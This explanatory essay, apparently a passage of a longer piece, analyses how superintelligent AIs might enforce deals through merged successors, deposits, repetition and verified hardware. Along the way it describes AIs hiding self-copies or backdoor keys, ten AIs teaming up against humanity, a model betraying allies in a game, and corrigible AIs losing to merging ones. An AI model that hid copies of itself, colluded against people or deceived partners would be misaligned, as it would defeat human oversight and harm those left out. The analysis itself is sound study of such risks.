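In the merger game, each player submits a joint plan and a fallback. The joint plan specifies what both players will do, and may include coin tosses. The fallback specifies only what the player itself will do. If the two joint plans are identical, the players carry out that plan. Otherwise, each plays its own fallback.

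A player's *security level* is the highest average payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the other player does. In the computing-time example, it is 0 for both AIs. The theorem is that the two games have the same equilibrium outcomes, which are all those that give each player at least its security level on average.

No equilibrium can give a player less than its security level. In the source-swapping game, a player getting less could switch to a program that ignores its opponent and plays a strategy that guarantees that level. In the merger game, it could propose a plan that the other player would never propose, with the same strategy as the fallback.

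The other direction starts from any plan that gives both players at least their security levels. In the merger game, both players propose this plan, and each chooses the fallback that hurts the other most. A player that proposes anything else faces the other's fallback. By the minimax theorem, a standard result about two-player games, that fallback can hold the player to its security level, so it gains nothing by switching. In the source-swapping game, Tennenholtz's construction also removes any gain from switching.

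Plans with coin tosses need an extra step. Suppose both AIs want a machine that they can't share. An AI that takes it alone gets 2, but if both try to take it, they wreck it and get nothing. If a shared coin toss decides who takes it, each gets 1 on average. If they choose independently and each takes the machine with probability *p*, each gets 2*p*(1 − *p*) on average, which is never more than 0.5.

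A joint successor can toss the coin itself. Two separate programs can achieve the same effect if each AI submits a 0 or a 1 with its program and Alpha wins when the sum is even. As long as one AI chooses at random, the other can't influence the odds. But Dai noticed that an AI that sees the other's number before choosing its own can always win. The AIs therefore have to commit to their numbers before revealing them, for example by exchanging hashes, as Alpha and Beta could do with their deposits.

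The theorem allows very unequal deals. In the exchange of computing time, a successor could give both AIs 2. It could also give the first AI 0 and the second about 2.67, by always handing over the first AI's block and handing over the second's only a third of the time. Dai accepted that the AIs would still have to bargain over terms, and said he was trying to eliminate courts rather than bargaining.

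### Why neither side loses by going first

Another participant objected that one of the AIs has to hand over its resources before the other does, and compared them to two people on the phone who agree to hang up on the count of three. Dai proposed writing the successor's program so that the order doesn't matter. If both AIs transfer their resources, the successor carries out the deal. If only one does, the successor acts as that AI would have acted without a deal.

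In the computing-time example, the successor swaps the blocks if it has the keys to both. If it has only one AI's keys, it keeps that AI's block for its owner's benefit. The payoffs are then as follows, with Alpha's first:

| | Beta transfers | Beta keeps its keys and defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alpha transfers** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Alpha keeps its keys and defects** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Alpha loses nothing by transferring, whatever Beta does, and gains 2 if Beta transfers too. The same is true for Beta, so neither has a reason to wait.

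This is easy for a swap of keys because "what Alpha would have done" is a single move. For a merger of everything the two AIs own, the successor might have to contain a complete copy of Alpha to take over if Beta backs out, and a complete copy of Beta in case Alpha backs out. Both copies would be opaque, so the successor would have to keep them sealed off from the rest of its program. A simpler option is to return the resources, as Alpha and Beta's sharing program returns a deposit. That works for keys and money but not for secrets, which the other side may already have learned.

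Once an AI has given all its computers to the successor, the successor can switch it off, because the AI is running on machines the successor now owns. Shutting down therefore doesn't pose a similar problem, even though each AI would rather wait until the other has shut down.

### Taking the copies apart

The AIs can't trust the successor unless they know that the finished machine matches the agreed design. If they trust no chipmaker's attestation, they have to build the hardware themselves. If Alpha has the better factory, Beta needs a way to check what it produces. Taking the machine apart would show whether it matches the design, but would also destroy it.

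Cryptographers solve problems of this kind with a method called *cut-and-choose*. Alpha builds *n* machines that are supposed to be identical. Beta picks one at random to keep and takes the others apart. If Alpha has rigged one machine, Beta keeps that one with probability 1/*n* and otherwise finds it when taking the others apart. With 100 machines, Alpha's trick succeeds 1% of the time.

*building trusted third parties*, an online proposal for distrustful AIs or spacefaring societies, gets the same protection from fewer machines. Alpha supplies a single machine that can build copies of itself. In each generation, Beta takes one copy apart to inspect it and lets another build the next generation. A clean machine builds only clean copies, so the last machine can be rigged only if every generation included a rigged copy and Beta inspected the wrong one each time. The chance of inspecting the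 wrong copy is ½ in each generation, so the chance of doing so in all *n* generations is 1/2ⁿ.

The proposal assumes that each side gains 1 from an honest deal, while a successful cheater gains 5 and the victim loses 1. Alpha's average gain from cheating after n generations is therefore 5/2ⁿ. That is 1.25 after two generations, which is still better than honesty, but only 0.625 after three. After 20 generations, Alpha's chance of success is less than one in a million, so honesty is the better choice even if a successful cheat is worth a million times as much as the deal. To get the same assurance from a single batch, Beta would have to take apart about a million machines.

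All of this depends on Beta recognising a rigged machine when it sees one. Suppose each inspection of a rigged machine finds the fault with probability *d*, independently of the others. If Alpha rigs *k* machines out of *n*, it succeeds only if Beta keeps one of them and misses the fault in the other *k* − 1, which has probability

(*k*/*n*)(1 − *d*)ᵏ⁻¹.

If *d* is 1, Alpha does best by rigging a single machine, and its chance of success is 1/*n*, as before. If *d* is 10% and there are 100 machines, Alpha does best by rigging nine or ten and succeeds 3.9% of the time, which is still a small risk for Beta. But if Alpha knows a kind of fault that Beta can't detect at all, it can rig every machine and be certain to succeed.

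The proposal also requires that Alpha be unable to predict Beta's random choices and that neither side have much better technology than the other. A rigged machine must not be able to repair itself when an inspection begins, so the designers could separate the computer from the parts that do the building, put inert material between them while Beta makes its choice, and cut the power before the inspection. Beta can cheat too, for example by supplying raw materials with tiny defects, so Alpha needs monitoring devices that erase their secret keys if they detect tampering.

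Cut-and-choose also reveals only how a machine differs from its design. If the design contains a backdoor, every copy will contain it too, and taking apart more copies won't help Beta find it.

### The original trust problem in a new form

A sceptic like Hotz can accept everything so far and still ask what the successor's design would be. Two superintelligent AIs would probably want a successor at least as capable as themselves. If the only way to get one is to train a large neural network, they would be handing everything they own to a third opaque agent.

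Building a network together has an advantage over inspecting an existing one. Goldwasser and her co-authors describe precautions against hidden backdoors that have to be in place before training, so they can be used for a joint successor but not for AIs that already exist. Dai was therefore at least partly right that a new AI is easier to check.

But a faithful training run can still produce a network with goals its designers didn't intend. Alpha and Beta would know that neither had sabotaged the successor, but not whether it would pursue their goals. To be sure of that, they would need a reliable way to give a neural network the goals they choose, or a way to build capable AI that isn't a neural network. People currently have neither. Dai's proposal assumes that AIs far more capable than people will find one.

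Alpha and Beta could also settle for a simple machine that divides a list of resources in a fixed way, which they could verify completely. Like the successor in the merger game, which carries out the plans it is given, the machine would need no values of its own. It would have the same limits as a simple delegate. If it returned the shares to Alpha and Beta while both were still running, they could go on to fight each other.

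### Hidden copies and reserves

Alpha might transfer almost everything but keep a secret data centre, or a copy of itself on a rented server. Joint construction can't reveal this, because it only shows what goes into the new machine.

Suppose each AI owns 100 units of resources and the successor serves both equally. If Alpha hides 10, the successor has 190 and spends 95 on Alpha's goals. With the hidden 10, Alpha has 105, a gain of 5 at Beta's expense. To discourage this, the AIs can program the successor to stop serving Alpha's goals if it discovers the reserve, which would leave Alpha with only the 10 hidden units. If the chance of discovery is *c*, Alpha can expect 105 − 95*c* from hiding the reserve. When *c* is more than about 5%, that is less than the 100 it would get by being honest. A successor that controls nearly all the world's resources and can search indefinitely would probably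 have a higher chance than that of finding the reserve.

So a small reserve of ordinary resources isn't much of a threat to the deal. A reserve is more dangerous if it is worth far more outside the successor than inside it. For example, Alpha could keep a backdoor key or a weapon that could destroy the successor. A copy of Alpha with either might be able to take everything back, and hiding it would take very little space.

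### Networks without separate values

In 2008, Dai described merging as averaging two utility functions, but a neural network has no explicit utility function to average. Richard Ngo, an independent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, made this objection to Dai directly. He accepted that joint construction might work for AIs whose code contains an explicit utility function, but said that building an uninterpretable network together would not solve the two sides' original problem.

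Dai had answered a similar criticism in 2019. He thought an AI wouldn't have to write out its utility function in symbols. The two AIs might only need to isolate the part of each network that evaluates outcomes, then train the successor on a weighted average of the two parts' outputs. If an AI's values were too entangled with the rest of its network for this, he expected it to lose out to AIs of similar ability with separable values, because those could merge and coordinate better.

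Evidence for the first step is thin. Current tools for reading networks often get details wrong, and slightly wrong values could harm an AI that is about to stake everything on them. The second step also assumes that an AI can have separable values without losing much ability. Ngo initially doubted that AIs with explicit utility functions could compete with neural networks. But he then observed that companies come close to having an explicit goal, shareholder value, and that this makes it easier for them to merge. Royal marriages could similarly unite countries, as in Spain, because a royal family's interests are much simpler than a country's. He came to think that the main obstacle to merging is that others can't read an agent's goals, more than that the agent lacks a utility function.

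An AI could also change its values to get a better deal. In Ngo's example, an AI says it should get more cake because it becomes very angry if it doesn't. This may begin as a lie, but the AI could then use Freeman's procedure to replace itself with a version that really does get angry, and its new source code would confirm the claim. Dai replied that the parties should bargain based on each AI's original values, which they could infer from its training records. Ngo was doubtful, because an AI can use as much intelligence to hide its goals as an equally capable rival can use to discover them.

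### A successor that breaks the rules of rationality

Even if two AIs can read each other's values perfectly, they may be unable to agree on a rational successor. In standard decision theory, a rational agent maximises *expected utility*, the average of its utilities for the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) describes a case in which two expected-utility maximisers would refuse to merge into a third.

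One AI wants to turn the universe into paperclips and the other into staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the universe becomes its favourite item, and 0 otherwise. At most one of them can succeed, and a destructive war, for example, could leave both with 0.

Suppose a successor with all their resources would have a 90% chance of reaching the paperclip goal or an 88% chance of reaching the staple goal, while in a war each AI would have a 20% chance of reaching its own goal. If the successor maximises the sum of the two utilities, it always makes paperclips, because 0.90 is more than 0.88. The staple AI would then get nothing, so it prefers war. If staples are given slightly more weight, the successor always makes staples, and the paperclip AI prefers war instead. If the weights make the two goals exactly equal in value, the successor is indifferent, and the smallest change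 in circumstances determines which goal it pursues.

A fair coin toss between the goals would give one AI a 45% chance of achieving its goal and the other a 44% chance, and both prefer that to war. But an agent that is rational in the standard sense, meaning that it maximises expected utility, never prefers a coin toss between two options to both of the options themselves. The expected utility of the toss is the average of the two options' utilities, which can't be higher than the larger one. So the AIs can agree on a successor that insists on tossing the coin, but not on one that maximises expected utility.

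One reply is to toss the coin first and then build a rational successor with the winner's goal. Ngo objects that the loser would have a strong motive to back out. The AIs can prevent that by transferring their resources to the successor and shutting down before it tosses the coin. The successor then departs from standard rationality only once and is an ordinary maximiser from then on. Ngo also objects that one side's interests would take priority indefinitely. A paperclip AI with Dai's all-or-nothing utility function might not mind, but most agents probably would.

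For many goals, the AIs don't need a coin. In Ngo's version of the problem, Alice and Bob each want as much cake as possible, and every extra slice is worth as much as the last. A successor that maximises a weighted average of their utilities then gives all the cake to whoever has more weight. But if each values *x* slices at √*x*, so that extra slices are worth less and less, the successor gives some cake to both and is still rational. It divides 100 slices 50–50 with equal weights, and about 69–31 with weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

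Dai's other example concerns beliefs. Two AIs find a safe with a combination lock, and the contents are worth 3 to each of them. Trying a combination costs $1, which each AI could otherwise spend on something worth 2 to it. Each AI is 90% sure it knows the combination, but they disagree about what it is. Trying its own guess is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 to each AI, which is more than 2, so both would try. A successor that averages their beliefs gives each guess a 45% chance. Each guess is worth 1.35 to the successor, which is less than 2, so it would try neither, and the AIs refuse to merge.

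No other compromise between their beliefs solves this. A guess is worth trying only if its chance of being right is more than two-thirds, and two different combinations can't both be that likely. Critch later argued that AIs with different beliefs would in effect bet on those beliefs. They would agree on a successor that gives more weight to the goals of whichever AI turns out to predict better, which also departs from a fixed weighted average.

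Dai's examples therefore don't show that mergers are impossible. He concluded that the standard definition of rationality suits individuals, and that an AI representing several parties may need a broader one. This adds a difficulty for opaque AIs, because a successor that uses coin tosses and shifting weights has a more complicated design for both sides to check.

### Whether people could join a merger

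Dai returned to the subject in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), responding to Robin Hanson. Hanson had compared people living among far more capable robots to retirees in a foreign country. Retirees don't need the locals to share their values as long as the law protects their property, so Hanson wanted robots and people to live under the same laws. Dai objected that AIs that can merge don't need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so they have no reason to maintain laws that would also protect people.

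He also saw a problem for AI safety. Some researchers want AI to be *corrigible*, meaning that it lets people shut it down or change it. A corrigible AI apparently couldn't merge with one that isn't corrigible in the same way, and might lose out to AIs that merge freely. One critic replied that the ability to coordinate should increase gradually, and that the AIs of the time couldn't merge at all. Another thought breaking agreements might be easier for AIs than for people, because software can copy itself anywhere, but a person has to hide a physical body.

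Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take a position close to Dai's. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says it is hard to say whether there will be several superhuman AIs of similar ability or a single dominant one. If there are several, the AIs might build one successor to represent their combined goals. They might also inspect each other's minds or, if that is too hard, redesign themselves to be readable or oversee the construction of another AI that they all trust. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that this may be a lot of trouble, but think reliable trust would be worth it.

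They argue that people couldn't take part in such deals. If an AI offered to build a jointly trusted AI with us, we could neither propose a sound design ourselves nor tell an honest proposal from a fraudulent one. The argument is persuasive for a successor with a mind of its own, since people can't yet verify the goals of the networks they train. It is less persuasive for a simple machine that carries out a fixed plan, because people can read a short specification and run a proof checker as well as an AI can.

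The page only partly answers Hotz. If AIs can redesign themselves or build a new AI that both understand, the opacity of today's networks needn't prevent cooperation. But the page presents these as possibilities and gives neither a design nor a method for checking one. Its argument therefore depends on much the same expectation that Yudkowsky expressed in the debate, that sufficiently intelligent AIs would find a way.

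## What makes an agreement hold

A joint successor permanently takes the decision away from the AIs that made it. Most deals don't do this, and the AIs keep running after their delegates have agreed. In the computing-time example, both delegates may run on attested machines, prove that they will cooperate and return the verdict "swap". But if the AIs still hold their own keys, their payoffs are the same as before. Each gets 2 if both obey the verdict, and 3 if it keeps its block while the other AI hands one over.

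### The chain of betrayals

One commenter on the Hotz–Yudkowsky debate put the sceptic's case as a story about ten superintelligent AIs that team up against humanity, agree to divide what people owned and promise never to betray each other. After winning, nine of them decide that the tenth's goals are too different from their own. They destroy it and again promise never to betray each other. Then eight turn on the ninth, and so on.

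AIs may refuse to join an attack if they can foresee becoming the next victims. Suppose they are almost equally strong, that any group stronger than the rest can take everything the rest own, and that each AI mainly wants to avoid being a victim. Two AIs are not safe, because the slightly stronger one wins. Three are safe, because if two of them removed the third, the weaker of the two would be next, so it refuses to join in. Groups of four, five or six are not safe, because three members can be strong enough to remove the others, and those three would then be safe. Seven are safe again. It takes at least four to overpower the rest, and any group of four to six would soon shrink to three, so some of its members would refuse. Ten AIs would therefore shrink to seven and stay there.

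So the chain can stop without enforcement, though three AIs still lose everything. The argument also requires each AI to know how strong the others are. An opaque AI that overestimates its own position may join a purge that ends up removing it. In the discussion under *Linkpost Robin Hanson why not wait on AI risk*, a commenter uses the same kind of reasoning to predict that AIs will side with each other against people, because if people and most of the AIs attacked a single AI, the attackers would have to wonder which of them was next.

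Nesov replied to the sceptic that AIs can find out whether others will follow a verdict, which he called the verdict's legitimacy. He also thought a wider society of agents might enforce respect for verdicts because it benefits from them.

Enforcement matters most, because an AI that is certain its partner will obey still does better by disobeying. Enforcement has to either remove the option of disobeying or impose a penalty larger than the 1 the AI gains from it.

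### Control of the resources

The most direct way to make an agreement hold is to give a mechanism the only working keys. An AI that has handed over its keys cannot break the agreement later, so its partner doesn't need to know anything about its character or plans.

Before the deal, the partner needs to know that the mechanism runs the agreed code and that nobody else has access to the resources. Attestation helps verify the code. Copies of keys can't be detected, but the mechanism can make them useless by switching to new keys as soon as it takes over. That works for computers and for money on a blockchain, but not for secrets.

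Control also depends on the people or machines that keep the mechanism running. In 2016, attackers exploited a bug in The DAO, an investment fund run by a program on the Ethereum blockchain, and took about $50 million. The program had followed its code, but the Ethereum community altered the blockchain to return the investors' money. The outcome depended on whether enough of the people running the blockchain accepted it, so legitimacy in Nesov's sense mattered even for an agreement enforced by code.

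A party may also become strong enough to take the resources by force. In the discussion of Dai's 2019 post on AI coordination, one participant imagined two countries that both know A would have a 90% chance of conquering B in a war that would cost each of them $1 trillion. If they could enforce agreements, they could roll a ten-sided die instead and save the money. If they can't, A goes to war even after losing the roll, which raises B's chance of being conquered from 90% to 99%. A could offer to pay B to surrender peacefully, but A could take the payment back afterward. The die is as readable and fair as any verified program, but without enforcement A can ignore the result.

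Even an expected shift in power can break an agreement. Suppose two AIs share 100 units equally, and a fight would give the winner everything but make each side lose 20. While they are evenly matched, fighting is worth 50 − 20 = 30 to each, so both prefer the agreement. Now suppose one of them will have a 90% chance of winning next year. Fighting will then be worth 70 to it, so it will demand at least 70 and leave the other at most 30. Attacking now is worth 30 to the other AI, so it does no worse than by waiting, and does better if it expects larger demands. Both would prefer to keep the equal split, but the rising AI can't commit to keeping it once it is stronger. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* (Leskelä, 2020), a survey of how AIs might make commitments, cites theories of international relations that trace wars mainly to this lack of reliable commitments.

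### Deposits

The AIs can keep their own keys if disobedience is expensive enough. Suppose each gives a deposit *d* to a third party, which returns it to an AI that cooperates and keeps it if the AI defects. One AI's payoffs are then:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2 | −1 |
| **Defect** | 3 − *d* | −*d* |

Without the deposit, defecting is worth 1 more than cooperating in both columns. Any deposit above 1 therefore makes cooperation the better choice, whatever the other AI does. With a deposit of 1.5, defecting brings 1.5 if the other AI cooperates and −1.5 if it defects, while cooperating brings 2 and −1. A deposit suits opaque agents because neither has to predict the other. The contracts in the experiments by Tewolde and colleagues have the same effect, except that the penalty goes to the other player.

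But the third party has to find out who defected. Suppose it catches a defector with probability *q* and wrongly punishes a cooperator with probability *e*. Defecting still gains 1, but it raises the expected loss from *ed* to *qd*, so cooperation is better only if the deposit *d* is greater than 1/(*q* − *e*). If *q* is 90% and *e* is 10%, a deposit above 1.25 is enough. If *q* is 30% and *e* is 20%, it has to be above 10. A cooperator would then lose more than 2 on average to wrongful punishment, which wipes out its gain from the deal.

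The AIs also have to trust whoever holds the deposits. In a January 2026 experiment, *So Long Sucker*, language models played the four-player game of the same name, which players can win only by eventually betraying their allies. Gemini 3 Flash repeatedly offered to keep other players' chips safe in an "alliance bank" and return them later, then declared the bank closed. The bank was an institution in name only, because Gemini had sole control of the chips. In the 16 games among four copies of Gemini, the bank never came up, and the copies took turns instead. The game rewards betrayal by design and Gemini's usual opponents were weaker models, so we can't infer from this result how often models would do this elsewhere.

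A neutral holder can also be part of a badly designed scheme. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) compares two published schemes for holding a payment until a buyer has received the goods. In one, a seller who can publish a self-executing program can force the buyer to dispute a delivery that arrived, and the buyer then loses its deposit. The other is immune to such attacks. So two AIs that verify the program holding their deposits also have to consider what other binding programs each of them could publish.

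Deposits are especially useful when both sides know when their dealings will end. Suppose two AIs plan exactly ten swaps, each worth 2 to each AI. They have no reason to cooperate in the tenth swap, so they have none in the ninth either, and so on back to the first, as in joint simulation with a known limit. If whoever defects first forfeits a deposit of slightly more than 1, both have reason to cooperate in all ten swaps, and each gains 20 in total. *Refundable Deposits* (2026) proves a more general result. If players are patient enough and the game is long enough, deposits can support almost any outcome that players could sustain in repeated play by threatening to return to an equilibrium of the single game, and the total cost of the deposits stays small.

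A deposit stops working when an AI would gain more by defecting than it would lose by forfeiting the deposit. If a shortage doubles what a block of computing time is worth to its holder, the gain from defecting rises from 1 to 2, and a deposit of 1.5 is too small. A deposit is also useless against an AI that has become strong enough to seize it. And when the deal covers nearly everything the AIs own, neither has enough left to deposit.

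### Repetition

If the AIs expect to keep trading, they may not need a third party at all. Suppose both follow Nash's rule of cooperating until the first betrayal and defecting ever after. Let δ (delta) be the *discount factor*, which is how much a payoff in the next round counts compared with the same payoff now. It can also stand for the chance that there will be a next round. Cooperating forever is worth

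2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ).

Defecting brings 3 once and then nothing. Cooperation is at least as good if 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3, or equivalently if δ ≥ 1/3.

For any prisoner's dilemma, the threshold discount factor is (T − R)/(T − P). *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives an example in which it is 1/2, and warns that this threshold can easily lead researchers to misread their results. If learning agents in that game defect at a discount factor of 0.4 and cooperate at 0.6, the change reflects the threshold and shows little about the agents.

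*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) entered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in tournaments against classic strategies such as tit for tat, and varied the chance that play would continue after each round. That chance was 90%, 75% or 25%, and the payoffs also put the threshold at 1/2, so permanent punishment could support cooperation in the first two cases but not in the third. The models gave reasons for almost 32,000 moves, and often discussed how long the game was likely to last and what strategy their opponent was using. But they played quite differently from each other. Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models stayed cooperative even in hostile groups, where this lost them many points. These models are now outdated, but two AIs that both understand the value of future rounds could still fail to settle on cooperation.

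Each AI must also be able to see what the other did. If a defection goes unnoticed with probability *m*, for instance because an AI delivered a slightly slower block than it promised, the threshold rises from 1/3 to 1/(3 − 2*m*). The threshold is 1/2 if half of defections go unnoticed and about 0.83 if nine in ten do. Mistaking cooperation for defection is also a problem. If there is a 1% chance of this in each round, permanent punishment ends the partnership within 100 rounds in 63% of cases.

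The same threat can work between strangers if everyone hears about every defection. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) studies language models that gossip publicly. In its game, agents take turns giving help, and each time the giver loses *c* and the receiver gains *b*. If every defection is public and ends cooperation for everyone, helping is an equilibrium when δ is at least *c*/*b*. In the computing-time example, the giver of a block loses 1 and the receiver gains 3, so the threshold is again 1/3.

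In practice, reputations are harder to use. As Tewolde and colleagues explain, an agent that knows only that a stranger has defected can't tell whether the stranger was cheating or punishing a cheat. The agent may also need to identify those that cooperate with everyone, since they leave the work of punishing cheats to others. An AI might also escape its reputation by returning under a new name. Requiring a deposit from newcomers would make doing so less attractive.

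Repetition does least to sustain cooperation when one deal is much bigger than the others. With a discount factor of 0.9, all future swaps together are worth 18 to each AI. If the current swap is *K* times the usual size, defecting gains an extra *K*, so cooperation breaks down when *K* is more than 18. A partner can learn little from years of honest small trades about what an AI will do in that deal. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* makes this objection and adds that as stakes rise, it becomes possible to wipe out a rival, leaving nobody to punish the betrayal. A reader replied that AIs could use their early dealings to arrange for many small decisions, rather than a few large ones, to settle the important questions. That is sensible for dividing a stock of resources, but it doesn't help if some technology gives whoever gets it first a decisive advantage.

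### Agreeing on the terms

Even when a deal is fully enforceable, the parties have to choose its terms, and usually many different terms would be stable. Jesse Clifton, DiGiovanni's co-author on conditional disclosure, calls this choice the *equilibrium selection problem*. In his example, two players repeatedly play Chicken, a game in which each wants the other to give way and both suffer if neither does. If they take turns giving way, one player averages 1.75 and the other 0.5. To get equal payoffs of about 0.9, the first player has to give way twelve times for every seven times the second does. Either arrangement is stable if both players punish departures from it. But if each player enforces a different one, each sees the other as cheating, and they can punish each other indefinitely. The same problem could arise when AIs from two companies meet, even if each company's AIs are perfectly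 fair to one another.

Differing beliefs can be just as harmful. Suppose an AI threatens to do damage worth 100 unless its target pays 10. The target should pay only if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the AI has bound itself to carry out the threat. If the target puts the chance at 5% but the AI thinks the target puts it at 30%, the AI binds itself, the target refuses to pay, and the AI carries out the threat. Clifton suggests that developers agree before deployment on how their AIs will bargain and form such estimates, at least for the most important encounters.

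Without such an agreement, each AI has a reason to commit to its own terms before the others do. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, compares this to throwing the steering wheel out of the car in Chicken. The first driver to do it wins, because the other can then only swerve or crash. If both do it at once, they crash. He worries that AIs will bind themselves before they have thought enough, because if they wait, others may limit their options first.

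In his example, two AIs modify themselves to resist anyone who bullies them, but they disagree about which requests are fair. One accepts the *Nash bargaining solution*, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other accepts the *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution*, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose the two AIs share 100 units of computing time, and the second can use only 50 of them. The Nash solution gives each AI 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first about 67 and the second about 33, because the first could get at most 100 and the second at most 50. The AIs may end up at war over this difference of about 17 units, even though each can defend its standard as fair.

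Commitments that respond to other commitments make the race to commit first worse. Landis and Schwartzbach illustrate this with the sealed letters in which British prime ministers tell submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. Ordering retaliation should deter an attack. But suppose an enemy can read the letter and has already bound itself to attack if the letter orders retaliation. The prime minister must then either order retaliation and trigger the attack, or leave the country without a deterrent. Whoever commits first has the advantage, even though both sides can read everything.

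There is no generally accepted solution to commitment races. The post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposed one in April 2025, but within days its author found a possibly fatal flaw, while still thinking the method might keep a small overlap between two sides' demands from escalating into disaster. Kokotajlo has suggested that AIs put off studying what their rivals might commit to until they have settled on a good way to bargain. He expects AIs to handle the problem better than people do, though he still counts it among his top priorities. One critic replied that even an AI that never gives in to bullies will suffer if it meets others that have already bound themselves to unfair demands.

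A shared program takes effect only if both parties accept the same text, which gives them a natural occasion to settle the terms. But an AI can announce that it will sign only a version that favours it, so the race to commit first may move to the choice of program.

### Whether AIs will coordinate better than people

Dai expects AIs to coordinate much more easily than people can, and on a larger scale. Apart from the possibility of AIs merging, his main argument is that AI designers can explore a far wider range of minds than evolution has produced. He expects some of those minds to be much better at coordination, and competition to favour them. One critic objected that, by similar reasoning, AIs should also become superhuman cheats. Dai replied that they would also be better at detecting cheats, so he saw no reason to expect more successful cheating among AIs than among people.

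Another participant thought bargaining was a big obstacle to human cooperation, but Dai considered enforcement a larger one. Big companies, for example, waste a great deal on shirking, supervision and infighting because nobody can enforce a deal in which everyone stops. If he is right, even AIs that bargain no better than people could gain a lot from mechanisms that enforce agreements. But competition doesn't necessarily favour cooperative minds. Another critic noted that it also rewards those who benefit from cooperation without contributing to it.

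Ngo doubts that AIs have a natural advantage. They may have a much wider range of goals and ways of thinking than people, which would make it harder for them to predict each other. Leskelä credits him with the related point that people, unlike independently trained AIs, share an evolutionary history that adapted them to social life. Opaque AIs might then be worse than people at convincing each other that they are honest.

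Matthew Barnett, who has argued against the idea that AIs will suddenly seize power, accepts that they will eventually coordinate better than people, but he expects them to be only modestly better when people hand over control. He also thinks AIs will mostly prefer trade and law to war, because fighting is wasteful and risky even for the stronger side. His critics answer that an AI might lose very little in a war on Earth compared with the resources it could win. An AI that expects a better model to replace it soon may also have to use its advantage quickly. The first reply depends on the size of the prize and the second on how long the AI expects to keep its position, and both factors also determine whether deposits and repetition work.

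Leskelä's survey takes neither side. It considers several ways for AIs to make credible commitments and finds serious drawbacks in each. For example, the AIs could build a much larger system to judge whether they are sincere, but this would take a lot of resources, and nobody knows how much larger the system would have to be. People still can't fully explain the behaviour of a worm with 302 neurons. A reader objected that researchers have mapped the worm's connections but not their strengths, whereas an AI could examine another AI's weights. Another reader asked whether such a system would in effect be a single ruler.

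An easier option is to extend trust that already exists. If AIs A and C can't understand each other but both trust B, B can vouch for each to the other. Whether such a B exists depends on which AIs happen to share a design or a history, and a dishonest B could deceive both A and C.

According to the survey, promises may be easier to make credible than threats. Two AIs that want a deal will both work to verify it, but the target of a threat has no reason to help its enemy prove that the threat is real. Simple automatic devices, such as a doomsday machine, are an exception because they need little explanation.

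### What human institutions have that AIs may lack

The institutions that let human strangers trade use control, deposits and repetition too. A court compares what a borrower did with what the contract required, and can seize property if the two don't match, without having to know whether the borrower was sincere. Banks and escrow agents hold deposits, and credit records make a default costly for years.

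An AI that works for a company can rely on the same institutions. If it breaks a contract, the other side can sue the company, which has assets to lose. *AI rights for human safety* proposes giving AIs themselves the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. These rights are meant to allow many small, profitable exchanges, which could give AIs and people a shared interest in peace.

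Human institutions also depend on conditions that may not hold for AIs. A court is much stronger than almost anyone who appears before it. People can't easily escape a debt by taking on a new identity. Most of them share enough language and custom for a judge to interpret a vague contract. Very few contracts are large enough to give the winner the means to abolish the court.

Superintelligent AIs dividing up the world would be in a position closer to that of states, since no court can reliably force the strongest states to obey. One commenter on Dai's post recalled that European powers fought each other constantly but divided up Africa more or less peacefully. Those powers couldn't read each other's intentions but still kept deals for a time, at the expense of the Africans they left out. However, they had ongoing relations and were roughly equal in strength, and by 1914 they were at war.

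AIs may be able to do what states never could and place much of their computing power and weapons under the control of a program that both sides have checked. This could partly replace the court they lack, but only as long as the program could withstand the strongest party, including any resources that party had held back.
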